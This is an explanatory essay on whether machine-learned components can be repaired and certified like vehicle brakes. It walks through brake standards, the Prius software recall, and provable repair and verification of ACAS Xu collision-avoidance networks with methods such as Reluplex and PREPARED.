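# Can a machine-learned system be repaired and certified as a safety function, as vehicle brakes are?

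## What a safety function is, and how a vehicle brake qualifies as one

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with equipment people depend on for protection, such as car brakes, railway signals and the valve that shuts down an overheating reactor. A safety function is a task that people rely on such equipment to perform correctly, so that the risk of a named hazard stays acceptably low. For most of the field's history, a person designed every part that performed a safety function and wrote down how it should behave. A machine-learned component instead gets its behaviour from training on data, and developers now use such components in cars, avionics and medical imaging. Engineers and regulators have not yet settled whether a learned component can perform a safety function on the same terms as a brake.

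The brake is a useful comparison because it is old, familiar and closely regulated. But a modern brake runs partly on software, which is approved in a different way from a brake pad.

### Risk and integrity levels

The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines risk as how often harm occurs combined with how severe it is. It calls a system safe once its risk falls below a level that society tolerates, so a safe system can still have accidents. That level is a social judgement and changes over time. The Wright brothers accepted risks that no airline passenger would accept today. In 2022 the fatality risk on commercial jets was 0.11 per million flights, which the study translates into one person flying daily for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident.

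A hazard is a condition of the system in which an accident can happen, such as a car that cannot slow down. *Safety*, a textbook chapter for people who build products with machine learning, argues that safety is a property of whole systems and that neither software nor a trained model can be safe or unsafe alone. In an example it takes from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, thicker walls make a gas tank more reliable because it is less likely to burst, but when it does burst, the pressure is higher and the explosion is worse. A cheap relief valve improves safety more. Certifying a component therefore always means certifying it for a stated function in a stated system.

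The rigour a safety function needs depends on the hazard, and standards express it as an integrity level. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, grades functions from SIL 1 to SIL 4. The National Academies suggest traffic lights as an example of SIL 1 and the flight controls of a fly-by-wire aircraft as one of SIL 4. IEC 61508 also sets out a 16-phase life cycle, from hazard analysis through design and testing to operation, because a mistake at any stage can make the protection fail.

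ISO 26262 adapts this scheme to road vehicles, with levels from ASIL A to ASIL D. Engineers rate each hazardous event on three scales: how badly it could injure someone, how much of the time the vehicle is in a situation where it could happen, and how well a typical driver could prevent the injury. The top rating on all three gives ASIL D, and each step down on any scale lowers the level by one. Loss of braking on all four wheels is a standard example of ASIL D, while loss on the rear wheels alone is rated ASIL C.

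### The brake's specification

A specification states what a component must do for every input it may meet, precisely enough that the component can be checked against it. The US specification for brakes is in eCFR's *Standard No. 135; Light vehicle brake systems*, part of the federal vehicle regulations. A car with everything working must stop from 100 km/h within 70 metres. The standard also requires tests with parts of the system disabled, and sets a stopping distance for each failure.

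| State of the brakes | Longest permitted stop from 100 km/h |
|---|---|
| Everything working | 70 m |
| Engine off, reserves charged | 70 m |
| Anti-lock system failed | 85 m |
| Variable brake proportioning (front-to-rear balance) failed | 110 m |
| One hydraulic circuit failed | 168 m |
| Power assistance failed and its reserve exhausted | 168 m |

Cars tested at lower speeds must stop within 0.10V + 0.0060V² metres, where V is the speed in km/h. The first term allows about a third of a second of travel before the brakes take effect, and the second corresponds to a steady deceleration of about 6.4 m/s². If one brake circuit fails, the coefficient on V² rises to 0.0158, which implies about 2.4 m/s². This is weak braking, but the car must still stop within a distance that anyone with a test track can check.

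The test conditions are equally exact. The air must be between 0 and 40 °C, the wind no stronger than 5 m/s, and the slope along the track no more than 1 percent. The road surface must have a peak friction coefficient of 1.02, measured dry. The driver may press the pedal with a force of no more than 500 newtons, and no wheel may lock for longer than a tenth of a second above 15 km/h. Where the eCFR text gives a range, the car must comply at every point in it.

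Real driving covers far more than this. A system's operating domain is the stated conditions (places, weather, speeds, traffic) in which it is meant to work, and for a car brake these include rain and ice. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 13-H* (2023), the brake rule that European countries, Japan and others apply, requires the service brake to halt the car "whatever its speed and load, on any up or down gradient". No laboratory tests every combination, but engineers can generalise from a few dozen stops because the brake responds smoothly to the pedal. The regulation requires the braking force to rise and fall in proportion to the driver's action on the pedal, so a brake that works at a light press and at a hard one will almost certainly work in between. Much of the trust in a brake test rests on this smoothness, which a trained network does not guarantee.

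The specification also doesn't cover when to brake. NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, has proposed dropping the requirement for a hand- or foot-operated brake control in vehicles that only automated systems will drive. The required stopping distances would stay the same, according to The Brake Report, a trade publication. The proposal illustrates the difference between stopping within 70 metres on command and deciding that the shape ahead is a child and that the car should brake. Developers give the second function to learned components.

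### Failures, redundancy and wear

Safety engineers distinguish random failures from systematic ones. A random failure, such as a split hose, comes from wear or chance damage, and engineers can assign it a rate per hour. A systematic failure is built into the design and recurs whenever the same conditions do. If a designer chose a hose material that softens at 90 °C, every car with that hose has the defect when it leaves the factory.

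Brake designers deal with random failure mainly through redundancy. One pedal works two hydraulic circuits, so a leak in one leaves the other intact, and the fluid reservoir has a separate compartment for each. UNECE states the underlying assumption that no more than one failure of the service brake occurs at a time.

The assumption depends on how quickly a failed circuit is noticed and repaired. Suppose, for illustration, that each circuit fails at random once in 100,000 hours, a rate λ of 10⁻⁵ per hour, and that a failed circuit goes unrepaired for a time τ. The rate at which both circuits end up out at once is then about 2λ²τ. If the driver notices the failure and has it repaired within ten hours of driving, that rate is 2 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. If nobody notices for 400 hours, it is forty times higher. The red warning lamp on the dashboard therefore improves safety as much as a large improvement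 in the hoses would. In the US test, engineers create a leak, confirm that the lamp comes on, and then measure the stops. UNECE goes further and forbids designs that depend on an automatic device that is idle until something breaks and could itself have failed unnoticed.

The same arithmetic fails if one cause can disable both circuits. The US leak test excludes structural failure of a housing that two circuits share. UNECE treats the pedal, the master cylinder and some other parts as not liable to break, provided they are generously sized and easy to maintain. A part whose failure would leave the car without even secondary braking must also be made of metal or an equivalent material. Every car therefore still has single points of failure, which regulators accept because of how the parts are designed. Redundancy also doesn't protect against a systematic failure that both copies share. For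 example, running the same software on two chips protects against a broken chip but not against a mistake in the program.

Wear is the most common way for a brake to deteriorate, and the regulations require that it can be checked. A mechanic must be able to judge the thickness of the linings from outside or underneath the car, or a sensor must warn the driver. At approval, the manufacturer declares the wear limit for discs and drums and how to measure it. At periodic inspections, inspectors must be able to generate the car's maximum braking force on rollers. When a pad reaches its limit, the mechanic fits another of the same tested type, which returns the brake to the condition in which it was approved. A separate rule, UN Regulation No 90, covers replacement parts.

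This kind of repair works because "the same part" has a strict meaning. Under UNECE rules, braking equipment with a component of a different shape, size or material counts as a different type, and an authority may not give it the same approval number.

Certification is the formal judgement that a product meets stated requirements. In countries that apply the UN rules, the manufacturer submits a list of components, a diagram, detailed drawings and a representative car. A technical service tests the car, and the authority grants or refuses approval. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars, and NHTSA can test them afterwards and order a recall.

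### What it takes to demonstrate a very low failure rate

For functions that work continuously or often, IEC 61508 sets a permitted rate of dangerous failure for each level. SIL 4 allows between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ per hour. The corresponding ISO 26262 hardware target for ASIL D is below 10⁻⁸ per hour. In the lecture *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?*, Dietterich (2025), a machine-learning researcher at Oregon State University, uses a similar number for a lorry on a motorway, an acceptable risk of death of one in 10⁸ hours.

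The obvious way to prove such a rate is to drive and wait. Suppose dangerous failures arrive at a constant rate r. The chance of seeing none in T hours is then e^(−rT). To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is no worse than r, the trial must be long enough that a component failing at rate r would have come through it clean only 5% of the time:

e^(−rT) = 0.05, so T = ln(20)/r ≈ 3/r.

For 10⁻⁸ per hour, this comes to 3 × 10⁸ hours, or about 34,000 vehicle-years of continuous driving, which would take a thousand cars 34 years. Cars driven an hour a day would need more than 800,000 vehicle-years in total. These figures assume no dangerous failures during the trial. A single one raises the requirement from 3/r to about 4.7/r.

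| Level | Highest permitted rate per hour | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence | Vehicle-years, driving continuously |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁵ | 34 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁶ | 340 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁷ | 3,400 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁸ | 34,000 |

Brake makers test springs, seals and valves separately, often under exaggerated heat and load, instead of running trials of this length. They then combine the measured failure rates with the kind of calculation given above for two circuits. This method depends on knowing how the parts fail and on the failures being largely independent. The millions of numbers inside a trained network are not parts in this sense, and nobody can look up a failure rate for any one of them.

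Simulation can partly solve this problem. In a technique Dietterich describes, engineers simulate situations where harm is likely, then weight each harmful outcome by how much rarer that situation is in normal operation. In a test of a learned runway detector, ordinary random sampling put 0.6% of its samples in regions where the detector failed. A guided search put 57.2% there, wasting far fewer samples, and from it the researchers estimated a failure probability of 5.8 × 10⁻³. That is about six failures in a thousand cases, which is far from the rates in the table. The estimate's accuracy also depends on the simulator and on the engineers' model of normal operation.

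Changing the software creates a further difficulty. If engineers alter it after 200 million hours, they must start again from zero unless they have an argument for why hours driven by the earlier version still count.

### Brake software and the Prius recall

Brake software has not demonstrated a failure rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour, so it would be unfair to hold a learned component to that rate on the ground that brake software has met it. The hourly rates in the standards describe random hardware failures. Software does not wear out, and a program with an error will produce that error every time the conditions for it arise, so an hourly rate mostly measures how often those conditions arise.

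Under both standards, assessors judge software by how people developed it. IEC 61508 prescribes techniques for each level: reviews, coding rules, tests that exercise every branch of the program and, at higher levels, tests showing that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself. ISO 26262 requires engineers to trace each safety requirement from the hazard down to the code and the test, and to work out the consequences of any change before making it. Assessors look for evidence that competent people searched systematically for mistakes.

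*Safety* distinguishes this evidence of a sound process from evidence of safe behaviour in the field, and notes that developers usually combine the two. They often present both in a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Developers divide a main claim, such as "the car stops when the driver presses the pedal", into smaller claims until a test result or an analysis can support each one.

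The process does not catch every mistake. In February 2010, nearly two years before the first edition of ISO 26262, Toyota recalled more than 400,000 hybrid cars worldwide, most of them the third-generation Prius, after drivers complained that braking faded for a moment on bumpy or icy roads. Software in a hybrid blends ordinary hydraulic braking with braking from the electric motor, which runs as a generator to slow the car. According to Toyota, the problem occurred when the anti-lock system activated and the car switched to hydraulic braking alone, which gave less force than the blend for the same pedal pressure. Drivers could restore the braking by pressing harder, but otherwise the car would travel further than they expected.

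This was a systematic failure. It was present in every car with that software, even though no part had worn out or broken, and it appeared only during a particular kind of braking on a particular road surface. The US standard was poorly suited to detecting such a failure, because its basic stopping test takes place on a dry, high-grip surface and the eCFR text still has a heading for anti-lock performance with only the word "Reserved" under it.

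Engineers traced a vague complaint about the feel of the pedal to the changeover between two modes of braking, which somebody had designed and could describe. They changed the anti-lock software so that the driver no longer lost braking force during the changeover. Toyota put the new version into cars on the production line, and dealers installed it in cars already sold. Because the change was confined to one function, engineers could work out which other behaviour it might affect and repeat the tests for that behaviour. This does not prove the fix correct, since corrections to ordinary software fairly often introduce new errors, but each step produced something an assessor could examine: the fault, its cause, the altered code and the test results.

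### How a model is trained, and where its faults are

Suppose a manufacturer wants a component that finds pedestrians in camera images. Nobody knows how to describe a pedestrian in terms of pixel brightness, so engineers collect many images and have people mark the pedestrians in them. They then set up a neural network, a long chain of multiplications and additions in which each step uses adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out more or less random, so the network's first answers are too.

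Training corrects them a little at a time. The engineers choose a loss function, a formula that gives a high score when the network misses a pedestrian or puts one in the wrong place and a low score when it is right. For each batch of images the computer calculates, for every weight w, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss L, and moves the weight the other way:

new w = w − η × (∂L/∂w),

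where η is a small step size. The National Academies put the number of weights at millions or billions. After a great many rounds the loss is low, though rarely zero, and the engineers stop. Even a loss of zero on the training images would guarantee nothing about the next image from the road.

Suppose the component misses a person pushing a bicycle at dusk. Its source code is a short, correct program for multiplying and adding, so a programmer has no faulty line to delete. The fault is somewhere in the weights, which are unlabelled. Each weight contributes a tiny amount to the answer for bicycles, and also for prams, lamp posts and people in raincoats. The committee says that inspecting the inside of a large model for errors or gaps in its coverage is impossible at present, although researchers are working on ways to explain network behaviour from the weights.

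Retraining is the usual remedy. Engineers add images of people with bicycles at dusk, or give such images more importance, and run the same training procedure again. This lowers the loss on those images, but it also changes weights the system uses for every other kind of image. Engineers then have to test the system on other cases, such as prams, to find out how retraining affected them.

Dietterich gives an example of how much a round of retraining can achieve. Researchers took recorded traffic scenes and altered the paths of other vehicles in simulation, within the limits of how vehicles can move, to make the scenes as difficult as possible for a learned driving system. Collisions rose by 376%. After the researchers retrained the system on the original data and the difficult scenes, it still collided in 17.7% of cases. This was an improvement, and the scenes were chosen to be far harder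 than normal driving. Dietterich does not say what further rounds would achieve. No one could have predicted the figure before retraining, whereas the Prius engineers knew what their new code was supposed to do before they loaded it.

The underlying problem is that, as Dietterich puts it, a learned component has no explicit statement of correct behaviour apart from its training data. On inputs that fall between the training examples, the network may behave sensibly or absurdly. The National Academies reproduce a well-known case in which AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, labelled a school bus an ostrich after a change to the photograph too slight for the eye to notice. A comparable brake would work at 60 km/h and 62 km/h but fail at 61.

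Engineers can write partial specifications, such as one requiring that similar inputs get the same answer: for all x and x′, if d(x, x′) < ε then f(x) = f(x′), where f is the model, d measures the distance between two inputs and ε is a small threshold. *Safety* points out that no useful model satisfies this everywhere, because any model that tells two things apart has a boundary between them, and inputs close together on either side of it get different answers. The formula also requires only consistency, not correctness, so a detector that always reported an empty road would satisfy it.

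Learned components differ from brake software, which qualifies mainly through process evidence. ISO 26262 presumes written requirements that engineers can trace into the code, and a perception network has little to trace. The committee also compares an error rate of 5%, which is excellent on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, with failure rates below 10⁻⁹ for critical subsystems, and calls the gap essentially impossible to close by statistical learning alone. The comparison is rough, because the 5% is per photograph, while standards for continuous functions use dangerous failures per hour. A car that misses a pedestrian in one video frame may detect her in the next. Still, the rates differ by a factor of more than ten million, and converting the units would remove little of that difference. The committee therefore advises designing the rest of the system on the assumption that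 perception will sometimes be wrong, for instance by adding a guard, a separate component that overrides the learned one when it leaves safe limits.

### Three questions for a repair

The Prius recall suggests what to ask when someone claims to have repaired a learned component or made one fit for a safety function.

Toyota's engineers could trace the brake fault to the changeover between braking modes. Saying that a network "struggles at dusk" describes a symptom but doesn't locate the fault, and neither does listing the images it got wrong.

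Repairing one fault can break behaviour that was correct elsewhere, which researchers call drawdown. Fitting a new brake pad of the approved type causes none, a software correction may cause some, and retraining can cause it anywhere the changed weights have an effect.

A passed test on the images that used to fail is part of the evidence an assessor will want for a repaired component. The assessor will also want to know what the component is supposed to do across its whole operating domain, and why evidence gathered before the repair still applies.

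## Provable repair of a small aircraft collision-avoidance network

A learned component is easiest to repair when it is small and someone has specified what it should do. Few components meet both conditions, and researchers' standard example of one that does is a set of neural networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has five inputs, five outputs and about 13,000 weights, and engineers can state in feet and radians which advice would be wrong. If guaranteed repair fails on these networks, it is unlikely to work on a pedestrian detector with millions of weights and no such specification.

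### From a score table to 45 networks

Large commercial aircraft must carry TCAS, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Engineers developed the ACAS X family to succeed it, and ACAS Xu is the version for unmanned aircraft. They calculated its advice without machine learning. They modeled an encounter between two aircraft as a Markov decision process, which gives the probability of each next situation after each action, and computed a score for every possible advisory in every situation. The aircraft looks up its situation in the resulting table and uses the advisory with the best score.

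The table is too big for the aircraft. The full version takes up hundreds of gigabytes, according to Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*. A version thinned by a factor of 180 still covered 120 million situations and took up over 2 GB. They wanted less than 120 MB so that the system could run on older avionics, because certifying new hardware is slow and expensive. They therefore trained a network to reproduce the table's scores, and it needed only 2.4 MB.

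Seven numbers describe an encounter: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they are no longer safely separated in height, and the previous advisory. The network scores five advisories: "clear of conflict", a weak turn left or right at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong turn left or right at 3 degrees per second. To make the lookup faster, the developers later replaced this network with 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time. Each takes the remaining five numbers as inputs and has six layers of 50 nodes.

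The network doesn't copy the table exactly. The best and second-best scores in the table are often close, so a small error can change the advice. With an ordinary loss function, Julian and colleagues' network kept only 72–74% of the table's turning advisories. When they penalised errors more heavily if these could give the wrong advisory the best score, it kept 90–94%. Yet a departure from the table is not always a fault, because in simulations of millions of encounters their network did better than the table on most measures of safety and efficiency. They attribute this to the network smoothing out the steps between table entries.

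These networks are research prototypes. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) describes them as the most widely used reference version in the literature, and proposes another compact way to store the table without a network. In service, a wrong advisory could turn an aircraft towards the intruder, as *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) points out.

### Ten written properties and how to check them

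Before 2017, engineers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but such tests cannot rule out a bad response to an input they didn't try. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) wrote down ten properties in *Reluplex* and looked for a proof or a counterexample for each.

| Property | Requirement | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower: score for "clear of conflict" stays within a fixed limit | 45 | Held on 41, time ran out on 4 |
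| 2 | Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Held on 1, failed on 35 |
| 3 | Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Held |
| 4 | Intruder straight ahead, flying away more slowly: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Held |
| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Held |
| 6 | Intruder far enough away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Held |
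| 7 | Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Time ran out |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advisory "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Failed |
| 9 | Intruder nearby, previous advisory "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | Held |
| 10 | Intruder far away, in a second network: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Held |

Each line is defined by numerical limits as exact as those in the brake standard. For property 3, the intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians (3.4 degrees) of dead ahead, and pointing almost straight back at the aircraft. The two aircraft fly at no less than 980 and 960 feet per second. At those speeds they would meet in under a second, so the property covers a very small part of what the system has to handle.

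To prove a property, a verification program must cover every input in such a range at once. This is difficult because each node applies a function named ReLU, relu(z) = max(0, z), which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. If each of the 300 nodes were fixed as either on (passing its number through) or off (giving zero), the whole network would reduce to a linear formula. Linear programming, a long-established method for solving lists of linear inequalities, could then quickly find an input that breaks the property or show that there is none. But 300 nodes allow 2³⁰⁰ on/off patterns, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is too many to check one by one.

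Reluplex, the program Katz and colleagues built, avoids trying every combination of "on" and "off". It first solves the linear part of the problem, temporarily allowing some nodes to have outputs that don't match their inputs. It then corrects the mismatches one at a time, and tries "on" and "off" separately for a node only if that node keeps needing correction. Doing this for about a tenth of the nodes was often enough to settle the rest. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) applies the same technique to convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition.

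The checks were still slow. Proving property 1 for the 41 networks where it held took about four and a half days of computing, and finding the counterexample to property 8 took 11 hours. Katz and colleagues also used rounded arithmetic and checked the accumulated error, which they say does not strictly guarantee a correct answer.

Most later verifiers enclose each node's function between straight lines and carry the resulting bounds through the network. This is faster, but loose bounds can leave a true property unproved. In *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026) report a way to draw these lines for many kinds of node. It verified up to 7.8 times as many properties as earlier methods.

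Katz and colleagues treated two of the failures in the table very differently. They accepted the violations of property 2 because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away, and the system did not need to meet that requirement. The violation of property 8 was a real fault. Property 8 covers an intruder that is behind and to the right, flying in nearly the same direction, when the aircraft will remain separated in height for another 100 seconds. If the previous advisory was "weak left", the network should repeat it or advise "clear of conflict", but for some inputs it gave a different advisory from the lookup table. This discrepancy had already appeared in simulations, and the team planned to remove it by retraining.

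### The smallest change that meets the specification

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, calculated new weights for that same faulty network. Their method starts with a repair set, a collection of inputs with the acceptable outputs for each. In a point specification, the inputs are a finite list, such as 752 photographs, each with its correct label. In a polytope specification, the inputs are all the points in regions with straight edges and flat sides, such as line segments, triangles or boxes, so there are infinitely many.

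A network with one input and two adjustable weights is enough to illustrate the method. Let

y = a·relu(x) + b·relu(x − 1), with a = 1 and b = 0.

At x = 2 the output is 2a + b, which is 2. If the specification allows at most 1.5 there, the repair must satisfy 2a + b ≤ 1.5. Lowering a by 0.25 achieves this with the smallest possible total change in the weights. Lowering b by 0.5 also works, but the change is twice as large.

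| Input | Original output | a lowered by 0.25 | b lowered by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| x = 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| x = 3 | 3 | 2.25 | 2 |

The smallest change to the weights also lowers the output at x = 1, where no fault had been reported. The larger change does not affect that output, because the second term is zero there, but it changes the output at x = 3 more. The size of a change in the weights is therefore only a rough guide to how much the behaviour changes. Which repair is smallest also depends on the measure. If engineers minimise the largest change to any one weight instead of the total change, both weights fall by one sixth.

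This example is easy because a and b multiply the outputs of the nodes, so y changes in proportion to each. A weight inside a node is harder to change. If the second node were relu(wx − 1), it would switch on at x = 1/w. Raising w from 1 to 2 would make its output steeper but also move the switching point from 1 to 0.5, so inputs between 0.5 and 1 would follow a different formula. In a deep network, changing one weight can move the switching points of many nodes. Sotoudeh and Thakur cite an earlier method that tackled this problem directly and had repaired only three points after running for a few days on an ACAS Xu network.

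Their solution is to separate the two jobs a weight does. They make two copies of the network. The first, the activation channel, keeps its original weights and determines which nodes are on for a given input. The second, the value channel, computes the output, but takes its on-off pattern from the first. The repair changes only the value channel. In the example, the node with w = 2 would still switch on at x = 1. For any fixed input x, the output then depends linearly on the weights of whichever single layer is to change:

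N′(x) = N(x) + JₓΔ,

where N is the original network, N′ the repaired one, and Δ the list of weight changes. The matrix Jₓ gives the change in each output per unit change in each weight. For an ordinary network this formula is an approximation that holds for small changes, but with the two channels separated it is exact.

Each requirement in the repair set is now a linear inequality in Δ. Given enough time, a linear-programming solver either finds the smallest Δ that satisfies them all or proves that no change to this layer can meet the specification. Ordinary retraining guarantees neither result, and if it fails, the engineers may only have chosen a poor step size.

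A whole region of inputs can be repaired in much the same way. Suppose y must be at most 1.5 for every x from 0 to 2. The graph of y has two straight pieces, which meet at x = 1, and a straight piece stays within a limit if both its ends do. Since the repair cannot move the meeting point, checking x = 0, 1 and 2 covers the infinitely many inputs between them. In networks with more inputs, the pieces are many-sided regions, and the solver needs an inequality for every corner.

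The separation can make the repaired network jump where the original was continuous. With w = 2 in the value channel, for example, the second node gives 0 just below x = 1 and 1 just above it. A brake test can cover the speeds between its trials only because braking force has no such jumps. Changing the last layer, as Sotoudeh and Thakur did with the aircraft network, doesn't cause this problem.

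### Three trials against fine-tuning

Sotoudeh and Thakur judged repairs by three quantities. Efficacy is the share of the repair set that the repaired network gets right, and their method guarantees 100% whenever it returns a repair. Generalization is the gain in accuracy on similar faulty inputs outside the repair set. Drawdown is measured on unrelated inputs:

drawdown = accuracy before repair − accuracy after repair.

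The paper compares its method with fine-tuning, which means further training on the repair set alone, and with a more cautious form of fine-tuning that changes only one layer and stops early.

| Task and method | Drawdown (points) | Generalization (points) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs: provable repair, best layer | 5.3 | not measured | 8 min 28 s |
| Photographs: fine-tuning, two settings | 13.4 and 15.4 | not measured | 2 h 33 min and 1 h 22 min |
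| Foggy digits: provable repair, layer 2 | 2.4 | 42.9 | 10 min 56 s |
| Foggy digits: provable repair, layer 3 | 5.9 | 46.0 | 18 s |
| Foggy digits: fine-tuning, better setting | 3.2 | 60.0 | 1.6 s |
| Foggy digits: fine-tuning, worse setting | 31.4 | 37.7 | 3.1 s |
| ACAS Xu: provable repair | 0 | 94.7 | 21 s |
| ACAS Xu: fine-tuning | 11.9 | about 96 | stopped after 78 min |

The photograph experiment used SqueezeNet, an image classifier with 18 layers and 727,626 weights. It was right on 93.6% of ordinary photographs from nine classes, but on only 18.6% of 752 pictures that such networks commonly get wrong. Provable repair corrected all 752, but lowered accuracy on the ordinary photographs by 5.3 points. That figure is for the best of the ten layers Sotoudeh and Thakur tried, and is probably a little too low because they chose the layer using the same 500 or so test photographs. Repairing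 early layers could reduce accuracy much more. Cautious fine-tuning did not reduce accuracy on the ordinary photographs, but it corrected the network's answers so that at most 28% of the 752 were right.

The handwritten-digit experiment used a small network of 88,010 weights. Each item in the repair set was a line from a clean image to the same image in fog, and every blend along the line had to keep the image's label. A set of 100 lines came to 16,024 corner points. With settings that suited the task, fine-tuning generalized better than provable repair, and its drawdown fell between those of provable repair on the two layers. But it gave no guarantee for blends it had not sampled, and in one run with 50 lines it left the network barely better than guessing. After the best provable repair, the network still misread about a third of the foggy digits outside the repair set.

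On the aircraft network, Sotoudeh and Thakur could not use property 8 as written. It covers a five-dimensional region, and the number of straight pieces grows very fast with the dimension. With 300 nodes, there are on the order of 300² = 90,000 pieces in two dimensions and 300⁵, or over two trillion, in five. They therefore took ten two-dimensional slices through the region. The property also allows either of two advisories, and a linear program cannot express "or", so at each corner they required whichever of the two the faulty network had scored higher.

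The solver found a repair in the last layer and proved that no other layer could provide one. The repaired network gave acceptable advice for every input on the ten slices. Outside them, the repair corrected 5,176 of 5,466 known counterexamples and broke none of another 5,466 inputs that had been right. Fine-tuning broke 650 of those inputs and raised the number of errors in its own sample of the repair set from 3 to 181. Cautious fine-tuning on the last two layers corrected all the known counterexamples outside the repair set and broke less than 1% of the inputs that had been right, but it also added errors inside the repair set.

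After the provable repair, 290 known counterexamples remained, so nobody could claim that property 8 held for the whole network. The calculation also did not explain the original mistake. The solver identified only a layer where a correction was possible, whereas Toyota's engineers knew which changeover had caused their fault before they changed the code.

### Later methods and larger networks

Much of the later work aims to extend the guarantee to larger regions or keep the repair more local. In *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2023), Tao, Nawas and colleagues removed the second channel, so the repaired network has the same structure as the original. Their method requires listing the corners of each region. A box in the five inputs of ACAS Xu has 32 corners, but a box around a small image of 784 pixels has 2⁷⁸⁴, or roughly 10²³⁶, which is too many to list.

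*Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks using Parametric Linear Relaxation* (Tao and Thakur, 2024) presents PREPARED, a method that needs no list of corners. It expresses limits on the output over the entire region as linear formulas in the new weights, then uses the solver to find weights that bring those limits inside the permitted range. PREPARED succeeded on all 423 problems taken from the 2022 round of VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verification programs. The best rival, which combined fine-tuning with a verifier, solved 185 within the ten-minute limit. In another 66 problems, a network had to satisfy all its listed properties together. PREPARED solved 62 and the best rival 48. Tao and Thakur built the rival methods themselves because no efficient method for the general problem existed.

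Limits of this kind can be looser than necessary. In the worked example, for x from 0 to 2, the first term is at most 2a and the second is at most 0 if b is negative, so adding the separate limits gives 2a. The program would accept a = 0.75 but miss the repair with b = −0.5, because the limit there is 2 although the true maximum is 1.5. The guarantee is sound for any repair PREPARED finds, but that repair may not be the smallest possible change, and PREPARED may fail to find a repair that exists.

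Other researchers change the network's behaviour only near the fault. Fu (2024), in *Neural network editing*, argues that altering weights can change a network's behaviour everywhere, and makes a local change to its function instead. *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2021) also claims to make local repairs with few side effects. Tao and Thakur argue that the 2021 method is neither sound nor complete, and that it takes a lot of time and memory because it adds a patch for every straight piece.

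The largest networks in this literature are now language models. Tao and Thakur used PREPARED to edit BERT, a language model they used to judge whether a text is positive or negative. Their 2025 paper, *Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks*, applied a related method, ProGrad, to versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 and to ResNet152, an image classifier. These models are far larger than SqueezeNet, but the guarantees are narrower than for the aircraft network. To keep the calculation manageable, both methods can freeze most of the network and edit only the last few layers. ProGrad also works on individual inputs rather than regions, and it controls the gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to each part of the input. An engineer can use it to make a classifier rely on the fish in a photograph rather than the coral behind it.

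Provable repair has been extended to other requirements, such as fairness in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026). Some recent repairs come without a guarantee. *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (2026) describes a search guided by Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors. *DeepProv* (2025) reports that adjusting selected nodes in a digit classifier raised its accuracy on deliberately distorted images from 5.3% to 73.1%, while its accuracy on clean images fell from 97.7% to 97.1%. An engineer might reasonably prefer that result to a proof about a hundred images, but an assessor would have to treat it as test evidence.

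### Objections to the guarantee, and the repairers' replies

The proof covers only what somebody specified. Ten slices of property 8 don't cover the whole property, and the ten properties together don't fully describe safe flying. PREPARED now handles whole regions and several properties at once, and a verifier can recheck the network after any change. On a network this small, engineers can redo the proofs in hours or days, whereas changing software that was validated by road testing may mean driving millions of hours again. But new proofs don't help with requirements nobody wrote down, and the episode with property 2 suggests that even experts may need several attempts to write the right ones. An aviation authority would want evidence that the requirements are correct and complete, as well as the proof.

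Specifications are harder to write for cameras, because nobody can define a pedestrian in pixels the way numerical limits define an intruder straight ahead. Researchers usually require instead that similar inputs get the same answer, and apply this rule only around images whose label people agree on. Katz and colleagues checked this property around five inputs of an ACAS Xu network, and Tao and Thakur used PREPARED to enforce it on image classifiers. Sotoudeh and Thakur's fog lines extend it to fog, a change that happens outdoors. These specifications are useful, but each covers only variations of an image that someone has already labelled. A new image of a pedestrian will usually fall outside all of them, so the engineer still has to measure generalization on a test set.

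Drawdown, too, is only measured, not proved. By the calculation used earlier for brakes, finding no breakages in 5,466 trials shows with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,800. That also assumes the trials were a random sample of the situations the aircraft will meet, and points taken from a few slices are not such a sample. Sotoudeh and Thakur argue that choosing the smallest change keeps drawdown low. Their results mostly support this, but the worked example shows why the smallest change need not do so.

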